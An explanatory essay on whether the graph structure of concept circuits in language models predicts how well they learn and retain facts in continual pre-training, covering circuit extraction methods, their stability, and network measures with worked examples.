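# Whether the structure of a concept's circuit predicts how well a language model learns and retains it

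## The question, and the experiment that raised it

Continual pre-training means training an already trained language model to predict the next word in new text. Developers use it because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training data, and because a general model often lacks the facts of a particular field. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding legal texts to improve a model's legal advice. Training a new model from scratch could add the same knowledge but would cost far more.

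A model learns some concepts in the new text easily and hardly learns others, and it forgets things it knew before, some of them badly. If trainers could predict which concepts a model will struggle to learn or will forget, they would know where to add training and what to protect. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed basing such predictions on the pattern of connections inside the model that produces its answers about a concept.

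### Forgetting, and what predicts it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge through new training. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989. A language model stores its knowledge in one shared set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes those weights to make the new text more predictable. This can damage the model's knowledge of an old fact that depends on the same weights, and the model's performance on the new text doesn't reveal the damage. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some old training examples into the new ones. Wang and colleagues found that even a small proportion of old examples limits forgetting substantially.

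How much a model forgets varies greatly with the set-up. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on web pages from after each model's knowledge cutoff, then tested them with questions drawn from daily news. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the figures were 7.7% and 10.2%. Some of these changes must be luck, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right about half the time. Taken together, the six models forgot little. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the web crawl, in which only 30–40% of the addresses were new, so the rest served as unplanned replay.

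In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they repeated a bare statement of each fact, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact instead, it answered 46% correctly. They then changed the training of an old fact separately from the training of the ten facts that followed it. Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention of the old fact by 37.6 percentage points, while changing how the old fact itself was trained made no clear difference.

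So a good part of forgetting depends on later training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), which mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters, also suggests this. It attributes forgetting to drift on the original training distribution, and finds that also training on data from that distribution greatly reduces forgetting if the model has enough capacity. A property of the concept itself can at best explain why the same later training makes a model forget one concept more than another.

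Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, is a poor guide to what the model learns. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages centred on 100 people and places, and questioned the models after every pass through the text. Loss fell steadily, but knowledge of the entities rose, fell and rose again, and the models never learned several of them. The strongest predictor of this knowledge was how often an entity had occurred in the original training data. But frequency is of limited use, because the models also repeatedly gained and lost knowledge of frequent entities, and because the developers of most open models have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot count occurrences.

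### The model as a graph

Circuit structure is appealing as a predictor because a trainer could measure it from the model without the original data. Measuring it requires representing the model as a graph.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, which helps the model make a verb agree with a subject several words back. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum, which all later components take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities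 for the next token.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from node *u* to node *v* when the output of *u* forms part of the input of *v*. Because of the running sum, each node has edges to all the nodes downstream of it, so even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 32,491 edges.

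A circuit is the part of this graph that produces one behaviour. In subject-verb agreement, for example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the plural sentence but replace the values on every edge outside the circuit with those from a run on the singular sentence. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the edges inside the circuit are enough to produce the behaviour, and Hanna and colleagues call the circuit faithful. They aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of a model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance.

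Yao and colleagues extended the idea from grammatical tasks to concepts. They define a concept circuit as the smallest set of internal connections they can find that reproduces most of the model's performance on all the facts about one concept. One connection can belong to the circuits of many concepts, and a concept's circuit changes as training changes the weights. But a circuit is a definite list of nodes and the connections between them, so one can measure how many of the possible connections are present and whether influence is concentrated in a few hubs.

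### Invented concepts, then invented people

Studying how a model learns a concept from the beginning requires a concept that it cannot have already encountered in training. Yao and colleagues therefore built FICO, a dataset of fictional concepts with made-up names but real relations. The relations come from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge in which each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. They kept the relations that describe stable properties of things: category, similarity and contrast, parts, properties and uses, and location. They dropped causes, events and word origins.

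ConceptNet lists several things a dog can do, including running and guarding your home. For each pair of concept and relation, the researchers keep one object and delete the others, so that each question has one right answer. Suppose they keep "run" and rename "dog" to "velk" (a name chosen for illustration). The fact is now the triple *velk, CapableOf, run*. Thirty sentences express it in different wordings, along the lines of "A velk can run".

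In stage 1 the model trains on these sentences, shuffled among those for all the other concepts, for ten passes. It therefore meets the fact 300 times. In stage 2 it trains on text that has nothing to do with velks. The test is a sentence opening in a wording that the training text did not contain, such as "One thing a velk is able to do is", and the measurement is the logit of "run" as the next token. Write ℓ₀ for this logit before training, ℓ₁ for its value after stage 1 and ℓ₂ for its value after stage 2. If the three values were 5, 21 and 2, the fact would have gained 16 points and then lost 19, which would leave it below its starting point. Averages over all the facts about a concept give the two quantities that the study tries to explain:

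- learning degree = average of (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)
- forgetting degree = average of (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

Taking differences matters because the answers, unlike the new names, are ordinary words. A model that has learned nothing about velks may still give "run" a fair score after "is able to".

The full training set has 1,000 concepts with 3,075 facts, written as 92,250 sentences of about eleven tokens each. Ten passes total 10.4 million tokens, far fewer than in an ordinary pre-training run. The test set covers 500 concepts and 1,586 facts, so a concept's learning degree is an average over only about three facts. A single odd fact can change that average considerably, and this noise limits how strongly any structural measure could correlate with it.

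For stage 2, the researchers used BIO, a dataset that Allen-Zhu and Li created to study how models store facts (*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, 2023). It consists of short biographies of 100,000 fictional people. A program draws each person's attributes independently and at random, except for the employer's city, which depends on the company. Each biography has six sentences, and the attributes come from lists of 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 companies (*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, 2023). The biographies don't describe what a thing is, what it has or what it can do, so no sentence in stage 2 contradicts what the model learned about the velk. Any loss of that knowledge is therefore a side effect of training on the biographies.

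In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Yao and colleagues ran the two stages on GPT-2 Large, which has about 0.7 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.2-1B. The revised version adds LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. It also reports a longer run in which GPT-2 Large went through FICO and BIO twice, with the same general pattern. All four models are small compared with those now in commercial use.

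In every model, concepts differed widely in how much they gained and lost. Even among the 20% of concepts with the highest learning degrees, the score of the right answer after stage 1 ranged from 18 to 24. It then fell by 14 to 26 points, with an average drop of 21.

A token's logit may fall partly because the logits of all tokens fell by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Large with log probabilities, which such a shift cannot affect, and found the same pattern. A change in score also doesn't correspond closely to the number of answers lost. When the model of O'Neill and colleagues failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it still kept a median of 69% of the gain in the log-probability of that fact's statement.

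The design largely rules out one rival explanation, that a model learns some concepts better because they occurred more often in its original training data. That frequency was the best predictor of learning in the Wikipedia experiment of Mousavi and colleagues. The names in FICO are invented, so no concept starts with this advantage, and every fact gets the same number of training sentences in stage 1. Some unevenness remains, because some concepts have more facts than others and some answer words are more common in the original training data. All concepts also go through the same stage 2, so differences in later training cannot explain differences in forgetting. However, stage 2 is a much harsher test than an ordinary update on fresh web pages, because it contains no replay and no overlap with stage 1. The two stages alone cannot show whether the concepts that lose most under these conditions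 would also lose most in a milder update.

### Correlation, forecast and cause

The experiment led to the claim that concepts with denser, more centralised circuits gain more while the model trains on them and lose more when it moves on to other text. From this, the January version inferred a trade-off in which redundancy (several routes for the same signal) helps learning, while modularity (the division of a network into loosely connected groups) protects memory.

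This claim raises three separate questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether structure correlates with learning and forgetting at all, so that ranking concepts by the density of their circuits gives a similar order to ranking them by how much they gained or lost. The experiment measured this directly and found a moderate correlation in all four models.

Whether structure predicts learning and forgetting is a harder question, because a prediction can use only information available beforehand. A circuit extracted at the end of stage 1 could predict later forgetting, but not the learning that already shaped it. A useful prediction must also be more accurate than simpler ones. The simplest alternative is to use ℓ₁, the right answer's score at the end of stage 1. ℓ₁ is part of both the learning degree and the forgetting degree, so a concept with a high ℓ₁ will tend to rank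 high on both, whatever its circuit looks like. If dense circuits merely reflect strong learning, a trainer could use ℓ₁ without extracting the circuit.

Another question is whether a circuit's density causes a concept to be easy to learn and easy to lose. If it does, changing the density while holding everything else fixed should change what the model retains. Comparing one concept with another cannot establish this, because a third factor may explain both the density and the score. For example, a velk whose properties closely resemble a real animal's might acquire a dense circuit and a high score because of that resemblance. A trainer choosing which old examples to replay can rely on a consistent correlation, but one hoping to reshape circuits so that knowledge lasts needs the structure to affect retention.

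## Extracting the circuit for one concept, and checking that it is stable

To find the circuit for a concept, researchers must work out which of a model's edges contribute to its answers. The most direct method is activation patching, in which they run the model on a prompt, replace the value on a single edge with its value from a different prompt, and record how much the answer changes. Each edge needs its own run, and larger models have far more edges. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted 231,877 edges in GPT-2 Medium and 886,597 in Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. They needed circuits for 500 concepts at many points in training, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a faster estimate that Hanna and colleagues had introduced.

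### Scoring the edges

EAP-IG compares two prompts. The clean prompt asks about the concept, for example "One thing a velk is able to do is", where the right answer is "run". The corrupted prompt is similar but has a different right answer. Yao and colleagues take this second answer from another concept, say a dorv (also invented for illustration), which can float. They measure the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one:

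- M = logit("run") − logit("float")

If the model gives "run" a logit of 21 and "float" a logit of 9, M is 12. The subtraction removes anything that raises both logits equally, such as the fact that a verb tends to follow these words.

The revised paper describes how the researchers choose the wrong answer, but not which corrupted prompt they pair with it. They must use one, because EAP-IG scores edges from the differences between two runs, and identical prompts would give every edge a score of zero. If the corrupted prompt changes only the name, as in "One thing a dorv is able to do is", the parts of the model that process "is able to do" behave much the same in both runs and get low scores. If it also changes the relation, those parts enter the circuit. Ou and colleagues, who studied facts about invented people, took corrupted prompts from the training text, choosing ones whose names had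 the same number of tokens as those in the clean prompts.

For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is:

- score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here zᵤ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Both are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each gₖ is a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input of *v* changes. The loss is −M, so it rises when the model does worse. To get gₖ, the researchers run the model on a blend of the two prompts, z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), where z and z′ are the lists of numbers that represent the clean and corrupted tokens as they enter the model. With m = 5, the value Hanna and colleagues chose, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.

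The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the corrupted value replaced the clean one on that edge. It is therefore positive for edges that help the model and negative for edges that push it towards the wrong answer.

The method averages several gradients because a single gradient can miss an edge's effect. Suppose M rises by 4 points per unit of signal on an edge until the signal reaches 1, and then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so removing it lowers M by 4 points. The older method, plain EAP, uses only the gradient at 2, which is zero, and so gives the edge a score of zero. With five blends, the signal takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 4 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 1.6 and the score is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, much closer to the true effect of 4.

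This flattening is called saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the facts in language models, notes that it often causes plain EAP to produce broken circuits that lack important intermediate components. Hanna and colleagues found an extreme case in subject-verb agreement, where plain EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, even though the task depends on that edge. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty after the researchers removed the parts that didn't connect to both the input and the output.

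EAP-IG only estimates the results of activation patching. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the activation patching scores. But on one of the tasks, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, its circuits stopped improving at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 80%.

### From scores to a circuit

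A concept has several facts, so the researchers combine the scores from all its prompts. They rank the edges by absolute score and take the fewest top-ranked edges that keep at least 70% of the full model's average logit difference. They measure each set's performance with the faithfulness test, putting corrupted values on all the other edges. Ranking by absolute score also includes harmful edges. Hanna and colleagues point out that a circuit of only helpful edges would perform better but would leave out part of what the model does.

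A toy model with an input, one attention head, one MLP and an output has six edges. Suppose its average logit difference over the velk's facts is 10 on the clean prompts and 0 on the corrupted ones. Of the 10 points, 4 reach the output through the head and then the MLP, 3 through the head alone, 2 through the MLP alone and 1 directly. An edge's score is the sum of the points that pass along it.

| Edge, from highest to lowest score | Score | Logit difference with this edge and all those above it |
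|---|---|---|
| input → head | 7 | 0 |
| MLP → output | 6 | 0 |
| head → MLP | 4 | 4 |
| head → output | 3 | 7 |
| input → MLP | 2 | 9 |
| input → output | 1 | 10 |

The two highest-scoring edges have no effect by themselves because they don't connect to each other. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by building the circuit backwards from the output, always adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part already built. The velk's circuit has four edges at the 70% threshold and five at the 80% threshold, which Yao and colleagues also tried.

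Suppose the model also reaches 10 on the dorv's facts, but 8 of those points come from the route through the head and then the MLP. Three edges are then enough to meet either threshold. The size of a circuit therefore depends on how many routes the points are spread across, which is why a threshold suits a study of redundancy.

Ou and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of edges for each model: 8,000 in GPT-2 Small, 20,000 in GPT-2 Medium, and 50,000 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. These were about 25% of all edges in the smallest model and 6% in the largest, enough for the circuits to reach over 70% of the model's performance. A fixed size is convenient for following a circuit through training, because the circuit has the same number of edges at every checkpoint (a saved state of the model). But it would remove much of the variation that Yao and colleagues wanted to study. With four edges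 each, the circuits for the velk and the dorv would have the same four components and therefore the same density. In larger models, density could still vary, but only because the same number of edges could connect different numbers of components.

One problem with a threshold is that it depends on what counts as zero. Hanna and colleagues use the model's performance on the corrupted prompts, b′, as zero. They subtract it from both the circuit's performance, m, and the full model's, b, to get (m − b′)/(b − b′). When GPT-2 small names the country of a capital city, its logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit therefore reaches 70% on their scale with a logit difference of 2.27, but it would need 4.28 without the subtraction. Yao and colleagues describe their threshold as a share of the full model's logit difference and don't mention subtracting anything.

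Performance also doesn't always improve as a circuit grows. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how far a circuit's response to a change of prompt differs from the full model's response. On one subject-verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges came within 27% of the full response. Adding more edges increased the error to around 80 times the full response. A rule that stops at the smallest sufficient set can therefore choose a circuit that matches the model only by luck. Averaging over many prompts smooths out such jumps, but few prompts are available for a single concept.

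Wu and colleagues also found that the worst errors occur where the full model responds weakly. On those prompts importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captures less of it. If the same holds for concepts, a weakly learned concept would need more edges to reach 70%. Circuit size would then depend partly on how well the model has learned the concept, which is one of the things the study is meant to explain. The effect on density is hard to predict, because the extra edges may bring in extra components.

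### How much circuits change with the prompts

Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may reach the same faithfulness, so a circuit that passes the threshold need not be the only one that does. This matters when researchers treat the shape of one circuit as a property of the concept, but not when they only need a circuit that can reproduce the model's answers.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested stability by bootstrap resampling. They drew prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and extracted the circuit again. They did this 100 times for three standard tasks in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The mean similarity was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal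 size means that they share about 72% of their edges.

Circuits in the LLaMA models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. On the task with two names, the overlap was 0.39 for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 0.67 for GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, it was 0.66 for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 1.00 for GPT-2 small. This matters for the concept experiment because LLaMA-3.2-1B was one of its four models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, to be called stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this threshold.

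Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the method. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With plain EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Changing the settings can alter a circuit even more. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA, the researchers ran seven versions of the method on each task and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit. On a task about years, the overlap was only 0.086 for a version that combined scores using medians instead of sums and also replaced the values on edges differently. On the task with two names, the overlap was 0.071 for a version that averaged the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts. But these circuits are a poor basis for judging stability. They had between 3 and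 33 edges, so a few edges can change the overlap a lot. On the task with two names, every circuit gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Concept circuits have to meet a performance threshold, so they may well agree more than this.

Despite this instability, the extracted circuits overlap somewhat. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small for the task about years, varying the data and the settings together. The edges in these circuits all came from the same set of 464, or 1.4% of the total, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The method seems to narrow the candidate edges reliably, but the selection among them seems rather arbitrary.

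### Different wordings, different circuits

Méloux and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with a mean overlap of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found a much stronger effect of wording when they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts. The prompts were built from many sentence templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. In another test, they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on a different prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

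The two results are probably compatible. A circuit extracted from a large set of prompts averages over many wordings, so another large set with a similar mix should give a similar circuit. A circuit extracted from a few prompts depends much more on their exact wording.

Wu and colleagues also offer a replacement for EAP-IG, called conductance-based edge attribution patching or CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient, as though the signal changed evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step. Write a₀, a₁, …, aₘ for the signal as the prompt moves from corrupted to clean, and h₀, h₁, …, hₘ₋₁ for the gradient of M at the start of each step:

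- EAP-IG: (aₘ − a₀) × (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₘ₋₁) / m
- CEAP: h₀(a₁ − a₀) + h₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + hₘ₋₁(aₘ − aₘ₋₁)

Suppose an edge's signal rises in two steps, from 0 to 9 while the gradient is 0, and then from 9 to 10 while the gradient is 4. CEAP gives the edge a score of 0 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 4, which equals its actual contribution. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives it 10 × 2 = 20, which could place it above edges that matter more. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a plain sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effect and EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

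Wu and colleagues compared the methods on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Overall, the circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful. But a better way of scoring edges can't remove the difference between templates, because the model uses different edges for them. Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, which earlier work had found to have smaller circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so it isn't clear that the models had learned one common procedure.

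### Three prompts per concept

Ou and colleagues used 300 examples for each circuit and found that using more took longer without improving the result. Yao and colleagues use only about three prompts for each concept's circuit, one for each of the concept's held-out facts. If an edge's effect varies between prompts by half its mean, the average over three prompts is typically off by about 29%, compared with 3% for 300 prompts. If it varies by as much as its mean, as it often did with plain EAP, the error with three prompts is about 58%. Edges with similar scores will therefore often change places in the ranking when the prompts change. Yao and colleagues repeated their analysis with other thresholds, models and lengths of training, but not with other samples of prompts.

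Structural measures can be stable even when the edges are not, because two circuits with hardly any edges in common can have the same density. This study depends on whether a concept with an unusually dense circuit on one set of prompts also has one on another set.

If the answer is often no, and the errors are random, the correlation between structure and learning will look weaker than it is. Statisticians call the share of the variation in a measure that is real, and not error, its reliability. For an ordinary correlation with independent errors:

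- observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of density × reliability of learning degree)

If the true correlation were 0.7 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.44. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the correlations that Yao and colleagues found, and the true correlations may be stronger.

Errors that depend on the wording are more worrying, because they can produce a correlation where none exists. Each template in FICO belongs to one relation, so concepts with different kinds of facts have prompts with different wordings. Suppose prompts about a thing's category produce denser circuits than prompts about its location, and the logits of the category answers also rise more in training. Concepts with mostly category facts would then have denser circuits and higher learning degrees than concepts with mostly location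 facts, even if density were unrelated to learning among prompts of the same kind.

There is some evidence that the kind of question affects the circuit. Hanna and colleagues tested a category task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "diamonds, and other" with "gems" or "gemstones". The smallest circuit they found that reached 85% of the model's performance was much larger than those for their other tasks. Yao and colleagues seem to use the same held-out prompts to extract a circuit and to measure the logits of the answers, so an odd wording could affect both the circuit and the logits. Testing more models doesn't rule this out if every model gets the same prompts.

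### A stability check

A trainer can test for both kinds of error by writing more prompts. Resampling the facts themselves is of little use, because three facts give only ten different samples, and one draw in nine consists of a single fact three times. Varying the wording works better:

1. Choose about 100 concepts, ranging from badly to well learned. Write ten wordings for each relation, and pair each prompt with a corrupted one that changes only the name of the concept. Score the edges for every prompt once and save the scores.
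2. For each concept, draw one wording per fact at random, average the saved scores and extract the circuit at the 70% threshold. Repeat this 100 times, calculate the mean overlap between the concept's circuits, and compare it with 0.8.
3. Calculate the density of every circuit. Divide the true variance between concepts by the sum of that variance and the average variance between draws for the same concept. The result is the reliability of a density based on one draw.
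4. Take one relation at a time, with the same wordings for every concept, and see whether density still correlates with learning degree.

The check takes little compute for a small model. Yao and colleagues report that extracting circuits for 7,140 concepts from GPT-2 Large took 83.4 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, the 10,000 extractions in the second step would take about two hours.

A trainer can accept an overlap below 0.8 for ranking concepts if the density is reliable, but not for protecting or changing particular edges, because another set of prompts would point to different edges. If the reliability is low, the trainer can average the densities over more wordings. Averaging ten draws would raise a reliability of 0.5 to about 0.9 if the errors are independent. More draws won't help if the correlation disappears in the fourth step, because that would suggest that the original ranking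 reflected the kinds of facts each concept has.

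## Describing a circuit's structure in numbers

To compare the circuits of hundreds of concepts, researchers have to reduce each one to a few numbers. Yao and colleagues use four standard network measures: density as a proxy for redundancy, the spread of eigenvector centrality for hub concentration, global efficiency for efficient signal flow, and mean core number for robustness. As the paper defines them, all four depend only on which components connect to which, so a strong edge in the circuit counts the same as a weak one.

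Two small graphs illustrate what each measure captures. Both have six nodes and seven edges, which are undirected for now.

- **Twin triangles:** nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge joins node 3 to node 4.
- **Chorded ring:** nodes 1 to 6 form a ring, and one edge runs across it from node 1 to node 4.

In each graph, two nodes have three edges and the other four have two.

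### Density

Density is the number of edges divided by the largest number the graph could have. With *n* nodes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for E edges:

- density = 2E / (n(n − 1))

NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, uses this formula for graphs whose edges have no direction. Both example graphs have a density of 14/30, or 0.467. In the toy model of the previous section, the velk's circuit has four of the six possible edges and a density of 0.67, while the dorv's has three and a density of 0.5.

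Yao and colleagues interpret higher density as a sign of more redundant connections. The velk's circuit does contain more routes than the dorv's, since signals can go from the head to the output directly or through the MLP. But one route contributes 4 points to the logit difference and the other 3, and if training damaged one, the other wouldn't make up for the lost points. Both routes also start with the edge from the input to the head, so damage to that edge would stop both. Extra routes protect the answer only if each is enough to produce it alone, and density doesn't measure whether they are.

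Density also tends to be high in very small graphs. A chain of three nodes has only one route from end to end, but it has two of its three possible edges, so its density is 0.67, well above that of the twin triangles. A high density can therefore mean that a circuit has many connections or just that it has few components.

### Eigenvector centrality

The number of edges at a node is a crude measure of its influence, because a connection to a busy node may matter more than a connection to an isolated one. Eigenvector centrality gives each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. If xᵢ is the score of node *i*, then:

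- λxᵢ = sum of xⱼ over all neighbours *j* of node *i*

The constant λ is the same for every node, and the measure uses the largest λ for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros.

In the example graphs, let *a* be the score of a node with three edges and *b* the score of a node with two. Each node with three edges has one neighbour that scores *a* and two that score *b*. Each node with two edges has one neighbour of each kind. The equations are therefore the same for both graphs:

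- λa = a + 2b
- λb = a + b

The solution is λ = 1 + √2 and a = √2 × b. This fixes only the ratio of the scores, so NetworkX scales them until their squares add up to 1. That gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.354.

Yao and colleagues measure hub concentration by the standard deviation of these scores, which is high when a few nodes have much higher scores than the rest. It is 0.069 in both example graphs, so it can't distinguish the twin triangles, where all signals between the two halves must pass through nodes 3 and 4, from the chorded ring, where signals can go around either of the two best-connected nodes.

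A less obvious problem is that the result depends on the size of the circuit. When the squares of the scores add up to 1, the standard deviation is:

- hub concentration = √(1/n − (mean score)²)

Hub concentration can never exceed 1/√n in a circuit with n nodes, so it tends to shrink as circuits grow. In a star graph, for example, one central node connects to 100 others, and there are no other connections. No graph of that size relies more on a single hub, but the star's hub concentration is only 0.063, slightly less than the 0.069 of the example graphs, whose scores are fairly even. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean reduces this problem, giving 0.82 for the star and 0.17 for the example graphs.

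Disconnected circuits cause another distortion. If a graph falls into separate pieces, all the nodes outside one piece will get a score of zero, according to *Eigenvector centrality of vertices*, a manual page for another graph library, igraph. Choosing edges purely by rank can produce such pieces, as the first two edges in the toy model did. The zeros would increase the standard deviation even if no component was a hub.

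### Global efficiency and mean core number

The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Global efficiency, which Vito Latora and Massimo Marchiori introduced in 2001, is the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes. A pair with no path between them counts as zero.

Both example graphs have seven pairs at distance 1. The twin triangles have four pairs at distance 2 and four at distance 3, while the chorded ring has six at distance 2 and two at distance 3:

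- twin triangles: (7 + 4/2 + 4/3) / 15 = 0.689
- chorded ring: (7 + 6/2 + 2/3) / 15 = 0.711

Yao and colleagues take a higher value to mean that signals can travel through the circuit more efficiently. A shorter route saves time in a road network, but a transformer always computes its layers in the same order, so a signal that skips most of them doesn't reach the output any sooner. The measure also ignores how much of the signal each edge carries.

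Global efficiency may add little information beyond density. If no two nodes are more than two steps apart, pairs joined by an edge count as 1 and all other pairs count as 1/2, so global efficiency equals (1 + density)/2. Any two components that both connect to the input are at most two steps apart if edge direction is ignored, so global efficiency will be close to this value in circuits where the input connects to most components.

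The fourth measure looks for a tightly connected core. A *k*-core is the largest part of a graph in which every node has at least *k* edges to other nodes in that part. To find it, researchers repeatedly remove nodes with fewer than *k* edges until none are left to remove. A node's core number is the highest *k* for which it belongs to a *k*-core, and the study averages this number over the circuit's nodes:

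- mean core number = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

In both example graphs, every node has at least two edges, so the whole graph is a 2-core. To look for a 3-core, we remove the four nodes that have only two edges. This leaves two nodes with one edge between them, so we remove those as well, and neither graph has a 3-core. Every node therefore has a core number of 2, and the mean is 2.

Yao and colleagues use the mean core number as a proxy for a circuit's resilience to disruption. But the twin triangles and the chorded ring have equal core numbers, even though removing the edge between nodes 3 and 4 splits the twin triangles in two, while the chorded ring stays connected if any one edge is removed. Further training may still disrupt a circuit whose graph stays connected in this way, because training changes many weights at once instead of deleting connections.

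### Modularity

None of the four measures shows whether a circuit divides into loosely connected groups. The January version of the paper nevertheless drew a conclusion about modularity. The usual way to measure it is the score *Q*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the share of edges that fall inside groups with the share to expect if the edges were placed at random while each node kept its number of edges. For a given division into groups:

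- Q = sum over all groups of [L/E − (D/2E)²]

L is the number of edges inside the group, D is the total number of edge ends at the group's nodes, and E is the number of edges in the whole graph. Because *Q* depends on how the graph is divided into groups, researchers try many divisions and report the highest value.

The best division of the twin triangles is into the two triangles. Each has three internal edges and seven edge ends:

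- Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.357

For the chorded ring, splitting the nodes into two groups of three gives at most 0.071. The best division puts nodes 1 to 4 in one group and nodes 5 and 6 in the other. The larger group has four internal edges and ten edge ends, and the smaller has one internal edge and four edge ends:

- Q = [4/7 − (10/14)²] + [1/7 − (4/14)²] = 0.122

| Measure | Twin triangles | Chorded ring |
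|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Hub concentration | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Global efficiency | 0.689 | 0.711 |
| Mean core number | 2 | 2 |
| Best modularity *Q* | 0.357 | 0.122 |

Three of the study's four measures are identical for the two graphs, and efficiency differs by about 3%, but one graph is nearly three times as modular as the other. Low density is therefore not evidence that a circuit is modular. Density and modularity are related only when every possible edge is present, in which case no division of the graph has a modularity above zero.

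If researchers applied *Q* to concept circuits, part of a high score could come from the model's architecture. *Q* compares a circuit with random graphs in which any two nodes can share an edge, but attention heads in the same layer never feed into each other. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by shuffling the circuit's edges only among connections that exist in the model, then checking whether the original circuit still scores higher than the shuffled versions.

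### Circuit entropy

Ou and colleagues measured centralisation differently, using the edge scores that the four measures above leave out. They divide the absolute score of each edge, |S(e)|, by the sum for the whole circuit, so that the shares P(e) add up to 1. Circuit entropy is then:

- P(e) = |S(e)| / sum of all absolute scores in the circuit
- H = −sum of P(e) × log P(e) over all edges

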